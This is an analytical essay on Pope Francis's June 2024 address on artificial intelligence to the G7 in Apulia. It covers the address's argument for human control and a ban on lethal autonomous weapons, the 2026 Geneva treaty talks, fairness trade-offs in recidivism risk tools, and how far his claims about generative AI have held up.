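# Pope Francis's address on artificial intelligence to the G7 summit in Apulia, June 2024

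## How a pope came to address the G7, and what he read aloud

On the afternoon of 14 June 2024, Pope Francis spoke about artificial intelligence to the leaders of the G7 at Borgo Egnazia, in the southern Italian region of Apulia. He was the first pope to take part in a G7 summit. Italy held the chair that year, and its prime minister, Giorgia Meloni, had invited him. The G7 is the yearly forum of Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States, and the European Union also takes part. Its leaders confer and issue joint statements, but the forum does not pass laws.

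Francis spoke in the outreach session, the part of a summit to which the host invites leaders from outside the group. White (2024), reporting for the National Catholic Reporter, named Javier Milei of Argentina, Narendra Modi of India and Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva of Brazil among the guests, and put the speech at twenty minutes. AI came first on the agenda, which also covered energy, Africa and the Mediterranean. Meloni (2024), in *President Meloni's opening address at the working session 'Artificial Intelligence, Energy, Africa-Mediterranean'*, announced two keynote speakers: Francis on AI, and Mohamed Ould Ghazouani, president of Mauritania and chair of the African Union, on what African nations expected.

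### The invitation

Meloni announced the pope's participation in a video on 26 April 2024. The Italian government's *G7* (2024), the English text of that announcement, gives her reasons. She thought AI might be the greatest anthropological challenge of the age, wanted rules to keep it under human control, and believed no government could manage this alone. In her view, the Holy See, the central government of the Catholic Church, had already done part of the ethical work through the Rome Call for AI Ethics, a voluntary statement of principles from February 2020, and "algorethics", the ethical moderation of algorithms from their design onwards. Italy would bring both to the other leaders' attention.

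Meloni had already urged the United Nations in September 2023 to put algorethics into practice, as Scaramuzzi (2024) recalled in La Repubblica. According to Agasso (2024) in La Stampa, her office and the Vatican had been in contact for some time, and the idea of inviting the pope grew out of their work together.

Each side also had plainer motives. Gregory Allen, who directs an AI centre at the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, told Shivaram (2024), in *Why G7 leaders are turning to a special guest*, that Italy was looking for new signatories to the Rome Call. Scaramuzzi thought that Meloni stood to gain international influence, and that Francis stood to gain a chance to raise his alarm with the powerful instead of going unheard. Archbishop Vincenzo Paglia, whose Pontifical Academy for Life had created the Rome Call, told Agasso that companies, universities and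 religious leaders had already joined it, and that the pope was now speaking directly to governments. A senior prelate, whom Agasso did not name, said Francis would also use the summit to renew his appeal for peace, above all in Ukraine and Gaza.

Il Sussidiario's *PAPA AL G7/ E intelligenza artificiale*, an Italian commentary on the speech, called it prophetic but also reductive to ask the pope about AI during two wars to which he had devoted so much effort. There was also reason to doubt that a famous guest would move the G7 to act. John Kirton, who directs the G7 Research Group in Toronto, compared the occasion with the 2005 summit at Gleneagles, where celebrity attention preceded a decision to cancel $40 billion of poor countries' debt. But in 2005, according to the Associated Press, a concert in London had drawn more than a million people. *Pope Francis becomes first pontiff to address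 G7 summit* (Winfield and Chan, 2024) pointed out that the leaders in Apulia faced no popular pressure of that kind.

### What the G7 and the pope had already said about AI

The G7 had begun its own work on AI in 2023, when it started the Hiroshima AI Process under Japan's chairmanship. The process produced guiding principles and a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI. Both are voluntary, but Allen told Shivaram that much of their language had been included in the European Union's AI Act, which is legally binding.

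The Vatican had been discussing AI for longer, hosting talks with scientists and technology executives in 2016 and again in 2020, according to Catholic News Agency. Francis's fullest statement before the summit was his message for the World Day of Peace of 1 January 2024, which the Vatican released in mid-December 2023. In *Artificial Intelligence and Peace*, Francis (2023) began by claiming that research and its products are never neutral, because they carry the values of the people who direct them. He preferred to speak of "forms of intelligence" in the plural, arguing that the systems differ greatly and that each can imitate only fragments of what human intelligence does. He then discussed where they might do harm: mortgages, hiring, asylum claims, predictions of reoffending, surveillance, disinformation and jobs. He also asked for "adequate, meaningful and consistent human oversight"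 of weapons.

At the end of the message, Francis urged states to adopt "a binding international treaty that regulates the development and use" of AI. He wanted the treaty to encourage good practice as well as prevent harm, and he wanted the poor and powerless to have a voice in the debate on regulation.

The G7 address draws heavily on this message, which supplies its first quotation and six of the eighteen footnotes in the prepared text. Neither version of the speech mentions the treaty, and Winfield and Chan noticed that Francis did not explicitly repeat his call. The omission is odd, because his audience included several governments whose support such a treaty would need to have much effect. Francis went further on weapons than he had in the message, calling for human control as a first step and eventually a ban.

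### Paolo Benanti's part

The speech contains a good deal of technical and philosophical vocabulary, which most likely came from Paolo Benanti. He is a Franciscan friar with a background in engineering and a doctorate in moral theology, and he teaches at the Pontifical Gregorian University in Rome. In 2024 he worked with both the Vatican, which he advised on the ethics of technology, and the Italian government, whose commission on AI and information he had chaired since January. He also sat on the United Nations' advisory body on AI.

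Accounts of Benanti's standing with Francis differ. The Associated Press wrote in a profile that he had "the ear of Pope Francis". Besmond de Senneville and Le Priol (2024), who interviewed him for La Croix on the eve of the speech, introduced him as the theologian who had advised the pope on AI. Benanti describes a smaller role. He told Heuer (2025), in *The Pope's AI guru on the human impact of tech*, "I'm only a consultant", and explained that consultants write documents when the Holy See asks them a specific question.

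The wording gives some further evidence of Benanti's influence. Francis speaks of a "techno-human condition", which is also the subtitle of one of Benanti's books. Benanti told La Croix that he had been the first to use the word "algorethics", in 2018, and the earliest papal use cited in the speech's footnotes dates from November 2019. Heuer's magazine, which a consulting firm publishes, printed sentences by Benanti beside sentences from the address as evidence that his ideas had shaped it. The pair on the techno-human condition match closely, but others share little beyond a concern for human dignity, which a pope would hardly have needed to take from Benanti.

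None of this establishes who wrote which parts of the speech. Il Sussidiario's commentator thought it clear that someone else had written large parts of it, but inferred this from Francis's lack of technical training. In a commentary for the Catholic daily Avvenire the day after the address, Benanti (2024) explained it at length, presented it as consistent with Francis's earlier concern for migrants and the environment, and took no credit for it. Benanti probably influenced the vocabulary, but any suggestion that he wrote the speech is a guess.

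### The argument of the prepared text

The speech exists in two versions. The longer one is the prepared text, which has an opening and three parts with headings. It went into the summit's official record, and the Holy See Press Office's *Participation of the Holy Father Francis in the G7 at Borgo Egnazia* (2024) includes it in English.

Francis begins by describing AI as a tool, a product of the creativity that God gave to human beings. People have always used tools to deal with the world, for both good and harm. He considers AI a special case because it can adapt to its task and choose means independently of the person using it. He distinguishes a machine's technical choice among options, made by fixed criteria or statistics, from a decision, in which a person can judge what ought to be done. He concludes that people must keep "proper human control" over what AI programs choose, and that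 states should ban lethal autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human action.

He next describes how AI works. It compares data to find correlations and can examine only what numbers can express, so its users tend to trust it too far. His examples are chatbots, generative AI and software that advises judges.

Francis then turns from how AI works to values. He argues that every technology arranges power among people and reflects its makers' view of the world, so AI needs an ethical purpose from the start. Because cultures rank values differently, he looks for shared principles instead of a single ranking, and finds them in algorethics and the Rome Call. In the last part, he warns of what he calls the technocratic paradigm, the habit of treating everything as an object to measure, control and use, and argues that only a healthy politics can resist it. Everyone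 should use AI well, he says, "but the onus is on politics" to make good use possible.

Two of these steps are in tension. Francis says in the opening that whether AI does good or harm depends on how it is used, but he later says that no innovation is neutral. Benanti had faced the same difficulty in his La Croix interview. He said that the car produced public spaces built for cars, whatever any one person thought about driving, but that a technology that shifts power in this way need not be bad. If Francis meant the same, then "use" has to include the choices of designers and legislators as well as those of individual users.

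### What the leaders heard

Francis told his audience that he had a long version and a short one, and that he would read only the short one. Catholic News Service's *World needs urgent political action to guide AI, pope tells G7* (2024) attributes this to a time limit on speakers in the session. The Holy See Press Office's Italian bulletin, *Partecipazione del Santo Padre Francesco al G7 a Borgo Egnazia* (2024), prints both versions, with a working transcript of the delivered text at the end. The passages that people quote most compare as follows.

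| Passage | Read aloud? | Difference between the texts |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on lethal autonomous weapons | Yes | None; Francis read the whole paragraph |
| Software that advises judges | No | In the prepared text only |
| Generative AI and students' essays | No | In the prepared text only |
| Algorethics and the Rome Call | Mostly | He left out a closing paragraph on the Rome Call's appeal to religions, organisations and companies |
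| Appeal to politics | Yes | He left out one sentence, on making AI a "bulwark" against the technocratic paradigm, and added several remarks |

The largest cut removed the whole part on how AI works, which weakened the spoken argument somewhat. Francis still told the leaders that AI might narrow people's view of the world to what numbers can express, and that the danger lay in its basic mechanism, but he had skipped the pages describing that mechanism. He kept the contrast between choosing and deciding but dropped the sentences that explain it, which appeal to *phronesis*, the Greek philosophers' word for practical wisdom. He also dropped a warning that neither users nor programmers will fully control advanced AI, which would have strengthened his demand for human control.

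Most of his additions were to the appeal to politics. After reading a passage on the failings of some politicians, he added that he meant only some of them. He quoted a predecessor, whom he did not name, as calling politics the highest form of charity. He recommended *Lord of the World*, an early twentieth-century English novel, for its picture of a future without politics in which everything becomes uniform. According to the transcript, he said "democratic" at one point where his text had "technocratic". He made a small but more important addition when he quoted his 2015 encyclical, *Laudato Si'*, on reforms that need not stop human creativity, adding the reassurance that they need not stop artificial intelligence either.

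The press confused the two versions from the first day because the Vatican had handed out the long one. Vatican News (2024), the Holy See's own outlet, reported the remarks on generative AI as spoken. White did the same with the remarks on the judges' software and a passage on flint knives. Catholic News Service knew that Francis had read only a portion but still quoted the "bulwark" sentence as spoken. News reports are therefore a poor guide to what the leaders heard, and the Italian transcript is the text to check.

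### What the leaders said that day

Meloni introduced the speech as "a historic moment". Afterwards, according to ANSA (2024), she told Francis that his words were "clearly an inspiration for each of us" and thanked him for staying to hear the others. Modi told the session that technology needs a human-centric approach to succeed, and presented India's AI programme under the motto "AI for All", according to his website, narendramodi.in. In the text published by the Indian Prime Minister's Office (2024), he also saw "deep convergence between the priorities of all countries". This was in keeping with Francis's theme, but Modi was referring to the whole agenda, including energy and Africa, and he took up none of the pope's specific demands.

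According to the Italian government's *Second day of the G7 Summit* (2024), the G7 leaders adopted their joint statement, the Apulia communiqué, at the end of the day's sessions. Winfield and Chan judged that it largely reflected the pope's concerns. However, officials negotiate such texts before their leaders meet, so the similarity is better evidence of how far the two sides already agreed than of any effect of the speech.

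Francis also held nine private meetings. Before the session he met Kristalina Georgieva of the International Monetary Fund, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, Emmanuel Macron and Justin Trudeau. Afterwards he met Modi, Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, William Ruto of Kenya, Lula and Joe Biden. The Holy See Press Office bulletin lists the names but not what was discussed, so it doesn't show whether AI came up.

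## Why decisions must stay with people, and the call to ban autonomous weapons

Francis's case for keeping people in charge of AI depends on his distinction between a machine's technical choice and a person's decision. In the prepared text, as the Holy See Press Office published it, the argument runs roughly like this:

1. A knife stays under the control of the person holding it, but AI, if designed to, can choose the means to a goal by itself.
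2. A decision demands more than such a choice. It takes "a practical evaluation", and for that people need *phronesis*, or practical wisdom.
3. If people came to depend on the choices of machines, they would lose the ability to decide about themselves and their lives.
4. People must therefore keep "proper human control" over what AI programs choose, because human dignity depends on it.
5. Killing is the extreme case, and no machine should ever choose to take a human life.

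Francis does not define "proper human control". It might mean that a person approves each thing the program does, that a person sets limits beforehand, or only that somebody can switch it off. He can hardly have meant that a person must approve every use of AI, since that would defeat the purpose of most software. Much of the argument about autonomous weapons since then has been about how much control is enough.

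Francis also argues for human control because machines lack practical wisdom and because people should have a say in their own lives. Both reasons apply when a program rejects a refugee's asylum claim, but only the first applies to killing in war, since a soldier under attack has no say in whether he dies, whether a person or a machine chose him as a target. The case against autonomous weapons therefore has to rest on the machine's lack of judgement and on a point from Francis's World Day of Peace message, that such a weapon can never be morally responsible. Somebody has to be able to recognise that a particular killing would be wrong, and be held responsible for it if it happens.

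Francis's wording on weapons is stricter than his distinction between choices and decisions requires. Elsewhere in the speech he allows machines to choose, provided that people control those choices and make the decisions, but he rules out letting a machine choose to kill.

### What Francis asked for

Francis called it urgent to "reconsider the development and use" of lethal autonomous weapons and "ultimately ban their use". He said governments should begin by committing to "ever greater and proper human control".

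Francis's request is more gradual than the headlines suggested. He asks for human control first and a ban eventually, with no date. The ban would cover only use, while governments would merely "reconsider" development. The Chemical Weapons Convention, by comparison, forbids states to develop, produce or stockpile the weapons as well as to use them. A government could stockpile autonomous weapons and still satisfy the letter of Francis's request, though he surely did not want that.

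States still dispute what counts as an autonomous weapon. The International Committee of the Red Cross's *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026) describes weapons that "select and apply force to targets without human intervention". According to Bot Mutiny's *Russia and US Seek to Block Binding Rules on Autonomous Weapons* (2026), a summary of reporting by the Guardian, United Nations experts settled on similar wording in September 2026, defining the weapons as able to identify, select and engage a target without needing to refer the matter to a human being. Neither definition mentions AI. Under both, a weapon is autonomous if no person intervenes between the selection of the target and the attack.

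Those experts work under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), the treaty through which states discuss autonomous weapons in Geneva. The Holy See is a party to it, and its diplomats there had called for a ban since 2014. Francis brought that position to a new audience, leaders who instruct their countries' diplomats in Geneva.

The timing was reasonable too. In late 2023 the parties had given the expert group a new mandate to "consider and formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument", without prejudging what kind of instrument it would be (quoted by the United Nations disarmament office, UNODA, 2025). When Francis spoke, the group had more than two years left to do so.

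### Whether the commander has already decided

A defender of autonomous weapons can accept everything Francis says about choice and decision and still reject the ban. Suppose a commander makes a practical evaluation of the situation and orders a weapon to attack any tank inside a given area for the next hour. The weapon then applies fixed criteria, as Francis says machines do. On this account, the commander made the decision and the weapon only carried it out.

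The objection works well for some systems, such as a ship's automatic gun for shooting down incoming missiles, because the crew who switch it on know nearly everything that matters about what it will hit. It works badly when the user knows little. The ICRC complains that users of autonomous weapons probably won't know who or what the weapon will strike, or when and where. A commander in that position has decided to attack a category of targets, but nobody has decided whether to attack the man climbing out of the tank to surrender. Practical wisdom, as Aristotle described it, concerns particular cases as well as general rules, so Francis could have made more use of his appeal to *phronesis* here. His case is also helped by a warning in his prepared text, which he did not read out, that neither users nor programmers will fully control advanced AI.

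I would not follow from this that every weapon with an automatic function belongs under the ban.

France has proposed a workable distinction, banning fully autonomous weapons and regulating those with some autonomous functions. Francis's absolute statement about machines and killing does not help separate the two kinds of weapon.

### Whether such weapons could spare civilians

Other defenders of autonomous weapons argue from consequences. The roboticist Ronald Arkin, for example, has long held that machines might one day obey the laws of war better than soldiers do, because they feel neither fear nor anger and need not shoot first to save themselves. If he is right, a ban would lead to more civilian deaths.

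Craig Douglas Albert, a Catholic who directs graduate programmes in intelligence and security studies at Augusta University, wrote *A Catholic Security Scholar’s Case for Responsible Military AI* (2026) in response to *Magnifica Humanitas*, the first encyclical, or formal teaching letter, of Francis's successor, Leo XIV. Albert says he receives the letter with deep reverence, but he thinks democracies must be prepared to use AI in war to protect the human dignity that Leo defends. He wants them to keep developing military AI with "much better, stronger guardrails".

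Albert disagrees with Leo partly about war in general. Catholic teaching has long allowed a war of legitimate defence under strict conditions, including that peaceful means have failed and that the war will not cause greater evils than it prevents. Leo calls this "just war" theory outdated but keeps a right to self-defence "in the strictest sense". Albert grants that people have better ways to settle conflicts but doubts that the theory is obsolete.

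On weapons, Leo writes in the encyclical that nobody may entrust "lethal or otherwise irreversible decisions" to artificial systems. This goes further than Francis's request because it covers any decision that people cannot undo. It could still be compatible with Albert's programme if his guardrails include a person who decides on each use of lethal force. Leo and Albert would have to disagree only about systems that kill without such a person.

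The encyclical also contains a Catholic reply to the argument from results. Leo warns that AI makes conflict faster and more impersonal, "lowering the threshold for resorting to violence". An autonomous weapon might kill fewer civilians in each attack and still lead to more deaths overall, if governments attacked more often because it was easy. Accuracy tests cannot show whether that would happen, and there is little experience to judge from. Activists told the Associated Press, in ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), that drones able to strike independently had been used in a few conflicts but not widely deployed.

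Leo's other reply is that "No algorithm can make war morally acceptable". Even if that is true, it doesn't answer Arkin, who claims only that an algorithm could make war less bad. If the machines proved more careful than soldiers, and governments didn't fight more as a result, Francis would have to explain why some civilians should die so that a person makes the decision. His speech doesn't answer this objection, which is the hardest he faces.

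### Software that proposes targets

Much military AI suggests targets for people to approve and does not fire anything itself. The bombing of a school in Minab, Iran, on 28 February 2026 shows that a ban on autonomous weapons might do little about such software.

The American strike killed at least 175 people, according to Bot Mutiny's summary of the Guardian's reporting. The targeting included input from Maven, an AI system run by the company Palantir. Neither Maven nor anyone who reviewed its data flagged that the site had become a school.

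If people approved the target, Maven was not a lethal autonomous weapon by either definition, and the ban would not have applied to it. This account also does not show that the software caused the mistake, because an officer with an old file and no computer could have made it too.

Francis's demand for proper human control is more relevant here than his call to ban autonomous weapons. People reviewed Maven's data and still missed the school, and a person's approval does not protect anyone if it becomes a formality. Francis warned of the same danger in the prepared text, where he said that software for judges might in practice determine the final decision.

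### What the G7 leaders signed

The Apulia communiqué has one paragraph on military AI, in which the G7 leaders recognised "the need for a framework for responsible development and use". They welcomed the states that had endorsed two non-binding texts from 2023, the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy and the REAIM Call to Action, and encouraged others to join. Their aim was to ensure that military AI is responsible, complies with international law and "enhances international security".

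The communiqué's paragraph on military AI contains no ban and no mention of human control. It was not a reply to Francis, because AFP quoted its first sentence from a draft that same day. Francis wanted governments to give up a kind of weapon, while the leaders wanted to use military AI well. They were firmer about courts, agreeing two paragraphs later that AI "must not interfere with the decision-making power of judges". The Associated Press judged that the communiqué largely reflected the pope's concerns, but it did not reflect his concerns about weapons.

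### From Apulia to Geneva

The CCW's expert group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, its chair told a preparatory meeting (United Nations, 2026). The CCW's Review Conference, in Geneva from 16 to 20 November, was to make the next decision. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, had set 2026 as the deadline for opening negotiations on a treaty.

Leo made his own appeal on 30 October, in an address that the Vatican published in Italian as *Partecipanti all'Incontro promosso dalla Pontificia Accademia per la Vita* (2026). *Pope Leo says AI 'must be disarmed' ahead of weapons talks* (Silverman, 2026) reports that Leo recalled Francis's words to the G7 about machines and killing. Leo urged the states meeting in Geneva to "take concrete steps toward banning lethal autonomous weapons". He also said more than Francis had about what control requires, including that it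 be informed, which is a useful addition after Minab. He asked for "effective, informed, and responsible human oversight" of decisions on life, freedom and the use of force.

Support for a treaty was broad. Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* reports that the campaign had counted 98 states in favour halfway through the conference, which 128 states were entitled to join as parties. Seven of them, with no major military power leading them, wanted to finish negotiating within a year: Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama.

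The G7 governments were divided. Bot Mutiny lists Italy, France and Germany in a coalition of 50 states that called on 22 October for a strict negotiating mandate. Britain, which had argued that existing humanitarian law was enough, did not join them. The United States preferred to let each state impose its own controls and, like Russia and Israel, opposed a timetable for binding rules. The positions of Canada and Japan are less clear, because the summary names only six of the coalition's members and neither country is among them.

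Because the conference worked by consensus, a few states could block stronger wording. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes the last night in detail, though Løvold writes for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty. The majority first gave up "protocol", which would have meant a binding text, in favour of "instrument". Under the draft at about two in the morning, states would still "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases. By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the reference to prohibitions and restrictions was gone. In *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (The New Indian Express, 2026), the conference president, Julien Thöni, confirmed the change of verb to AFP but did not name the objectors.

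States now have until 2028 to develop the instrument by consensus. The conference left the expert group to recommend whether the text should be legally binding, according to 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026) calls the result a collapse. The Swiss foreign ministry, whose ambassador had chaired the talks, called the result "a significant step forward" in a statement reproduced in Ziegler's *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (2026).

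The ministry is right to a small extent, because the old mandate was to formulate elements of an instrument and the new one is to draft the instrument. Thöni also expects the drafting to establish which weapons humanitarian law forbids and which it only regulates, so a ban remains possible. But Russia and the United States can each still veto one. Løvold concludes that states serious about binding rules must now look outside the CCW. Governments went outside it in 1997 to agree a treaty banning anti-personnel mines, which neither Russia nor the United States has joined.

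## What the speech says AI is and cannot do

Francis wanted people to keep control of AI partly because of what he thought machines could not do. He set out most of these limits in the second part of the prepared text, which he did not read aloud. In the version published by the Holy See Press Office, he describes AI as a problem-solving tool that runs chains of algebraic operations on data, looks for correlations and improves by modifying its own calculations. This is a fair short account of machine learning. He objects that users draw general conclusions about human beings from the answer to one narrow problem.

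### Software that predicts reoffending

Francis's main example is software that helps judges decide whether a prisoner may serve a sentence at home. He says it predicts whether the prisoner will commit the same crime again, using the type of offence, behaviour in prison and a psychological assessment. He says it also has access to the prisoner's ethnic origin, education and credit rating.

Real tools are similar but simpler. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (Singh and Castillo, 2026) examines RisCanvi, in use in Catalan prisons since 2009. RisCanvi takes 43 facts about a prisoner, of which 20 cannot change, such as his age at first offence, and 23 can, such as his level of education. A statistical formula turns these into a probability that he will return to prison for a new crime within five years of release, and cut-offs turn the probability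 into a low, medium or high risk level. Social workers, psychologists and lawyers on the prison staff use the level in their evaluations, which courts consider when he asks for parole.

Francis objects that prejudice enters through the data. Taken literally, his example is mostly wrong. In *Man and Machine*, a review of largely American research, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) report that such tools do not use race as a predictor. The usual inputs are age, criminal record, pending charges and employment. But black defendants in the United States tend to be younger than white ones, so a formula that counts youth against defendants will affect black defendants more often.

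The outcome a tool predicts can also be skewed. COMPAS, a well-known American tool, counts a new arrest as reoffending, but Singh and Castillo point out that arrest rates often differ between groups. If the police watch one neighbourhood more closely than another, its residents will look more likely to reoffend, and removing race from the inputs won't correct that. Francis was therefore right about the mechanism but wrong about the inputs.

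He also objects that people can change and surprise us, which "a machine cannot take into account". RisCanvi includes 23 changeable facts to capture some of this, but it currently does so badly, because staff often reassess prisoners less often than every six months and progress is not guaranteed to lower the score. The scoring fault has a technical remedy, since Singh and Castillo built alternative formulas in which recorded progress can never count against a prisoner. American officials check for both of the problems Francis raises. The National Institute of Justice's *2023 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* (2024), on the tool for federal prisons, has sections on changes in risk scores and on racial and ethnic neutrality.

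A risk score only reflects how often people with similar records reoffended, so no redesign will let it identify the person who will change despite his record. Judges can't reliably identify him either. Francis's point is better as a moral one. *Antiqua et Nova* (2025), a note on AI that two Vatican departments issued seven months after the speech, presents it that way. It holds that nobody should use a person's past behaviour to deny him the opportunity to change, which could be true even if the prediction were accurate.

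### Why one tool can be both fair and unfair

In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica examined COMPAS scores for 7,214 defendants in Broward County, Florida. Among those who did not reoffend within two years, the tool had labelled 44.9% of black defendants and 23.5% of white defendants high-risk. Northpointe, which developed COMPAS, replied that defendants labelled high-risk reoffended at similar rates in both groups. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) concludes that both sides were right.

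In an invented example of how this can happen, a tool assesses two groups, A and B, of 1,000 people each and flags some people as likely to reoffend.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People who reoffend | 500 | 200 |
| Reoffenders whom the tool flags | 300 (60%) | 120 (60%) |
| All the people whom it flags | 500 | 200 |
| Share of flagged people who reoffend | 60% | 60% |
| Non-reoffenders whom it wrongly flags | 200 of 500 (40%) | 80 of 800 (10%) |

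The tool catches the same share of reoffenders in each group, and a flag means the same thing in each. Yet a person in A who would not reoffend is four times as likely to get a flag as a similar person in B. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, gives the formula that forces this result. If *p* is the share of a group that reoffends, *v* the share of flagged people who reoffend and *c* the share of reoffenders whom the tool catches, then:

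rate of wrong flags = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − *v*)/*v* × *c*

For A this is 1 × 2/3 × 0.6, or 40%. For B it is 1/4 × 2/3 × 0.6, or 10%. Only *p* differs. In the Florida data that Chouldechova used, 51% of black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended, so COMPAS could have equalised all three measures only if it had made no mistakes.

Suppose officials insisted on a 10% rate of wrong flags in A as well. The tool could then wrongly flag only 50 people there. If 60% of flagged people still reoffended, it would catch 75 of A's 500 reoffenders, or 15%, compared with 60% in B. If it still caught 300 of them, 86% of the people it flagged in A would reoffend, so a flag would indicate a higher chance of reoffending in A than in B.

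Arithmetic shows that officials must give up one of these equalities, but not which one. Chouldechova calls fairness "a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one". A prisoner who would not reoffend cares about the rate of wrong flags, a judge wants a flag to mean the same thing for everybody, and a future victim would want the tool to catch as many reoffenders as possible. The table doesn't show how bad it is to keep a harmless man in prison compared with releasing a dangerous one, or whether A's higher rate comes from more crime or more policing. Chouldechova cites estimates that a missed reoffender costs from 2.6 to more than 15 times as much as a wrong flag. Even if everyone agreed on a figure, they would still have to decide how to share the mistakes between the groups.

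A program can apply a cut-off to thousands of prisoners, but somebody has to decide where to set it and which group should bear more of the errors. This illustrates Francis's distinction between choice and decision better than his own examples do.

### Whether judges hand over the last word

Francis feared that the software might in practice determine a prisoner's future. So far there is little sign of this in American courts. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi find that risk tools have had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions. In the first randomised trial, judges followed the tool's recommendations 70% of the time, but their error rates did not differ significantly from those of judges who worked without it. Judges in Virginia changed their sentencing when the state introduced a tool, but they later relied on it less, according to *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal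 Justice* (2026).

That should reassure Francis only partly. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that when Virginia's judges departed from the tool's advice, being black was associated with a longer sentence. Leaving the decision to a person can introduce the same prejudice he feared would come from the data.

In Catalonia, the score has also gained influence through prosecutors. Singh and Castillo cite reports of cases in which prison staff lowered a high RisCanvi score and gave their reasons, but prosecutors then quoted the original score to oppose parole. The score hardly deserves that trust. RisCanvi was right about 71.5% of the 1,881 people released in 2019, but only 29% of those released reoffended, so predicting that nobody would reoffend would have been about as accurate. RisCanvi failed to identify 84% of those who reoffended.

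Singh and Castillo's preferred replacement would have missed only 31%, with smaller gaps between groups. But it would have wrongly flagged 28% of the people who stayed out of trouble, compared with 5% for RisCanvi, so a prisoner in that group might reasonably prefer RisCanvi.

The Apulia communiqué comes close to Francis's view here. In it, the G7 leaders said that AI must not interfere with judges' decision-making power or "judicial independence", but they didn't define interference. Any score that a judge reads may influence him, but a judge who freely follows a bad score still has his full decision-making power. The statement also protects only judges, although in Catalonia prison staff use the score before a court considers their evaluation.

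### Neutrality, opacity and companionship

Francis says an algorithm is "neither objective nor neutral". He illustrates this with a rule that multiplies X and Y if X is greater than Y, and otherwise divides them. The example is odd because the rule itself is impartial. The partiality comes from people's choices about what to measure, what to predict and which formula to use.

Singh and Castillo produced 78 formulas for predicting reoffending with similar accuracy and similar gaps between groups. All 78 gave the same prediction for nearly 70% of the prisoners in their test. For the rest, the prediction depended on which formula officials happened to adopt. Singh and Castillo propose giving each prisoner the lowest score that any of the formulas produces. This is defensible but not neutral, because it deliberately favors the prisoner.

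Francis adds that AI can examine only what numbers can express. This is true but restricts AI less than he suggests, because computers also turn text, pictures and sound into numbers. A court tool is limited mainly by what somebody has recorded. A judge might notice a prisoner's remorse, which the tool will not detect, but a bad mood or the prisoner's manner may also sway the judge.

Francis's claim that programmers struggle to understand how complex algorithms reach their results fits his own example of risk tools poorly. Most of these tools are old-fashioned formulas that anyone who had the weights could follow. When they are hard to understand, the cause is often secrecy. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi note, for example, that the company behind COMPAS publishes little about how the tool works.

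The claim does fit large language models, the systems behind chatbots. Training, rather than a programmer, sets the numbers inside them, so even their developers often can't say why they gave a particular answer. The Vatican made the same point about very deep neural networks in *Antiqua et Nova*, and added that it becomes difficult to determine who is responsible when an application does harm. Francis expected quantum computers to make such problems much worse, but they are already serious on ordinary chips.

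Francis predicted that chatbots would hold pleasant, reassuring conversations with people and form close relationships with them. He blamed the resulting mistakes on people's need for companionship or their assumption that whatever a machine calculates must be certain. The case of Character.AI, which offers AI companions, supports much of the worry about companionship. The company has faced lawsuits over the deaths of minors who used its service, though the lawsuits do not prove that the service caused the deaths.

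However, Francis may have misdescribed the mistake, because someone can know that an AI companion is a program and still become attached to it. The Vatican's later note allows for this by warning against using AI to replace human relationships, whether or not the user is deceived. It also accepts that AI could do good by helping people connect.

### Whether generative AI can produce anything new

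Francis's least accurate claim is that generative AI, the kind that writes text or makes pictures, is not really generative because it searches data for information and puts it together in the required style. He says it "does not develop new analyses or concepts" and considers an idea more valid the more often it finds it repeated.

A language model normally produces text by predicting it piece by piece, not by searching. The model is a network with a very large number of adjustable values. Developers give it text broken into small pieces and adjust the values so that it assigns a higher probability to the piece that comes next. To write an answer, the model calculates probabilities for the next piece, the software picks one and adds it to the text, and the calculation starts again. The model does not contain a library of documents to search, though it can reproduce some passages from its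 training. Many chatbots can also search the web, and Francis's description fits that feature reasonably well.

Francis was partly right about repetition. Ideas that appear often in the training text tend to get a higher probability, whether or not they are true, and this could well favour a dominant culture, as he feared. But developers also train models by rewarding good answers, such as correct solutions to mathematical problems, so a model doesn't always give the most common answer. Learning from existing text also doesn't necessarily limit a model to repeating it, just as it doesn't limit people.

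By late 2026, there were clear counterexamples to his claim in mathematics. In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart, and conjectured that the number of pairs grows only slightly faster than the number of points. An AI model disproved this in 2026. Mathematicians had repeated the conjecture for decades, so a program that could only endorse what it found most often would have endorsed it.

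The Jacobian conjecture, in algebra, concerns when a set of polynomial formulas can be reversed by other polynomial formulas. AI helped find a counterexample, which the mathematician Terence Tao discussed in July 2026. AI could not have simply retrieved this result, because no counterexample was known.

An AI system's proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, about the limits of quantum computers, came out in November. The proof implies that, for yes-or-no questions on most random inputs, a quantum computer can't get by with exponentially fewer reads of the data than an ordinary computer needs. Scott Aaronson, one of the two researchers the conjecture is named after, described the proof that month.

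These are new analyses by any ordinary standard. It is harder to say whether they contain new concepts, because a proof can be new while using familiar ideas, and people chose the problems. Francis denied that AI produces either, and he was wrong at least about analyses.

His description still fits much of what AI produces. Epoch AI, a research group, found in November 2026 that models tend to reuse existing ideas in research tasks.

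One likely reason for the contrast is that mathematics, unlike a research report, has a strict test of success, so a system can discard its failures and keep trying. Whatever the reason, Francis mistook a common weakness of these systems for a permanent limit.

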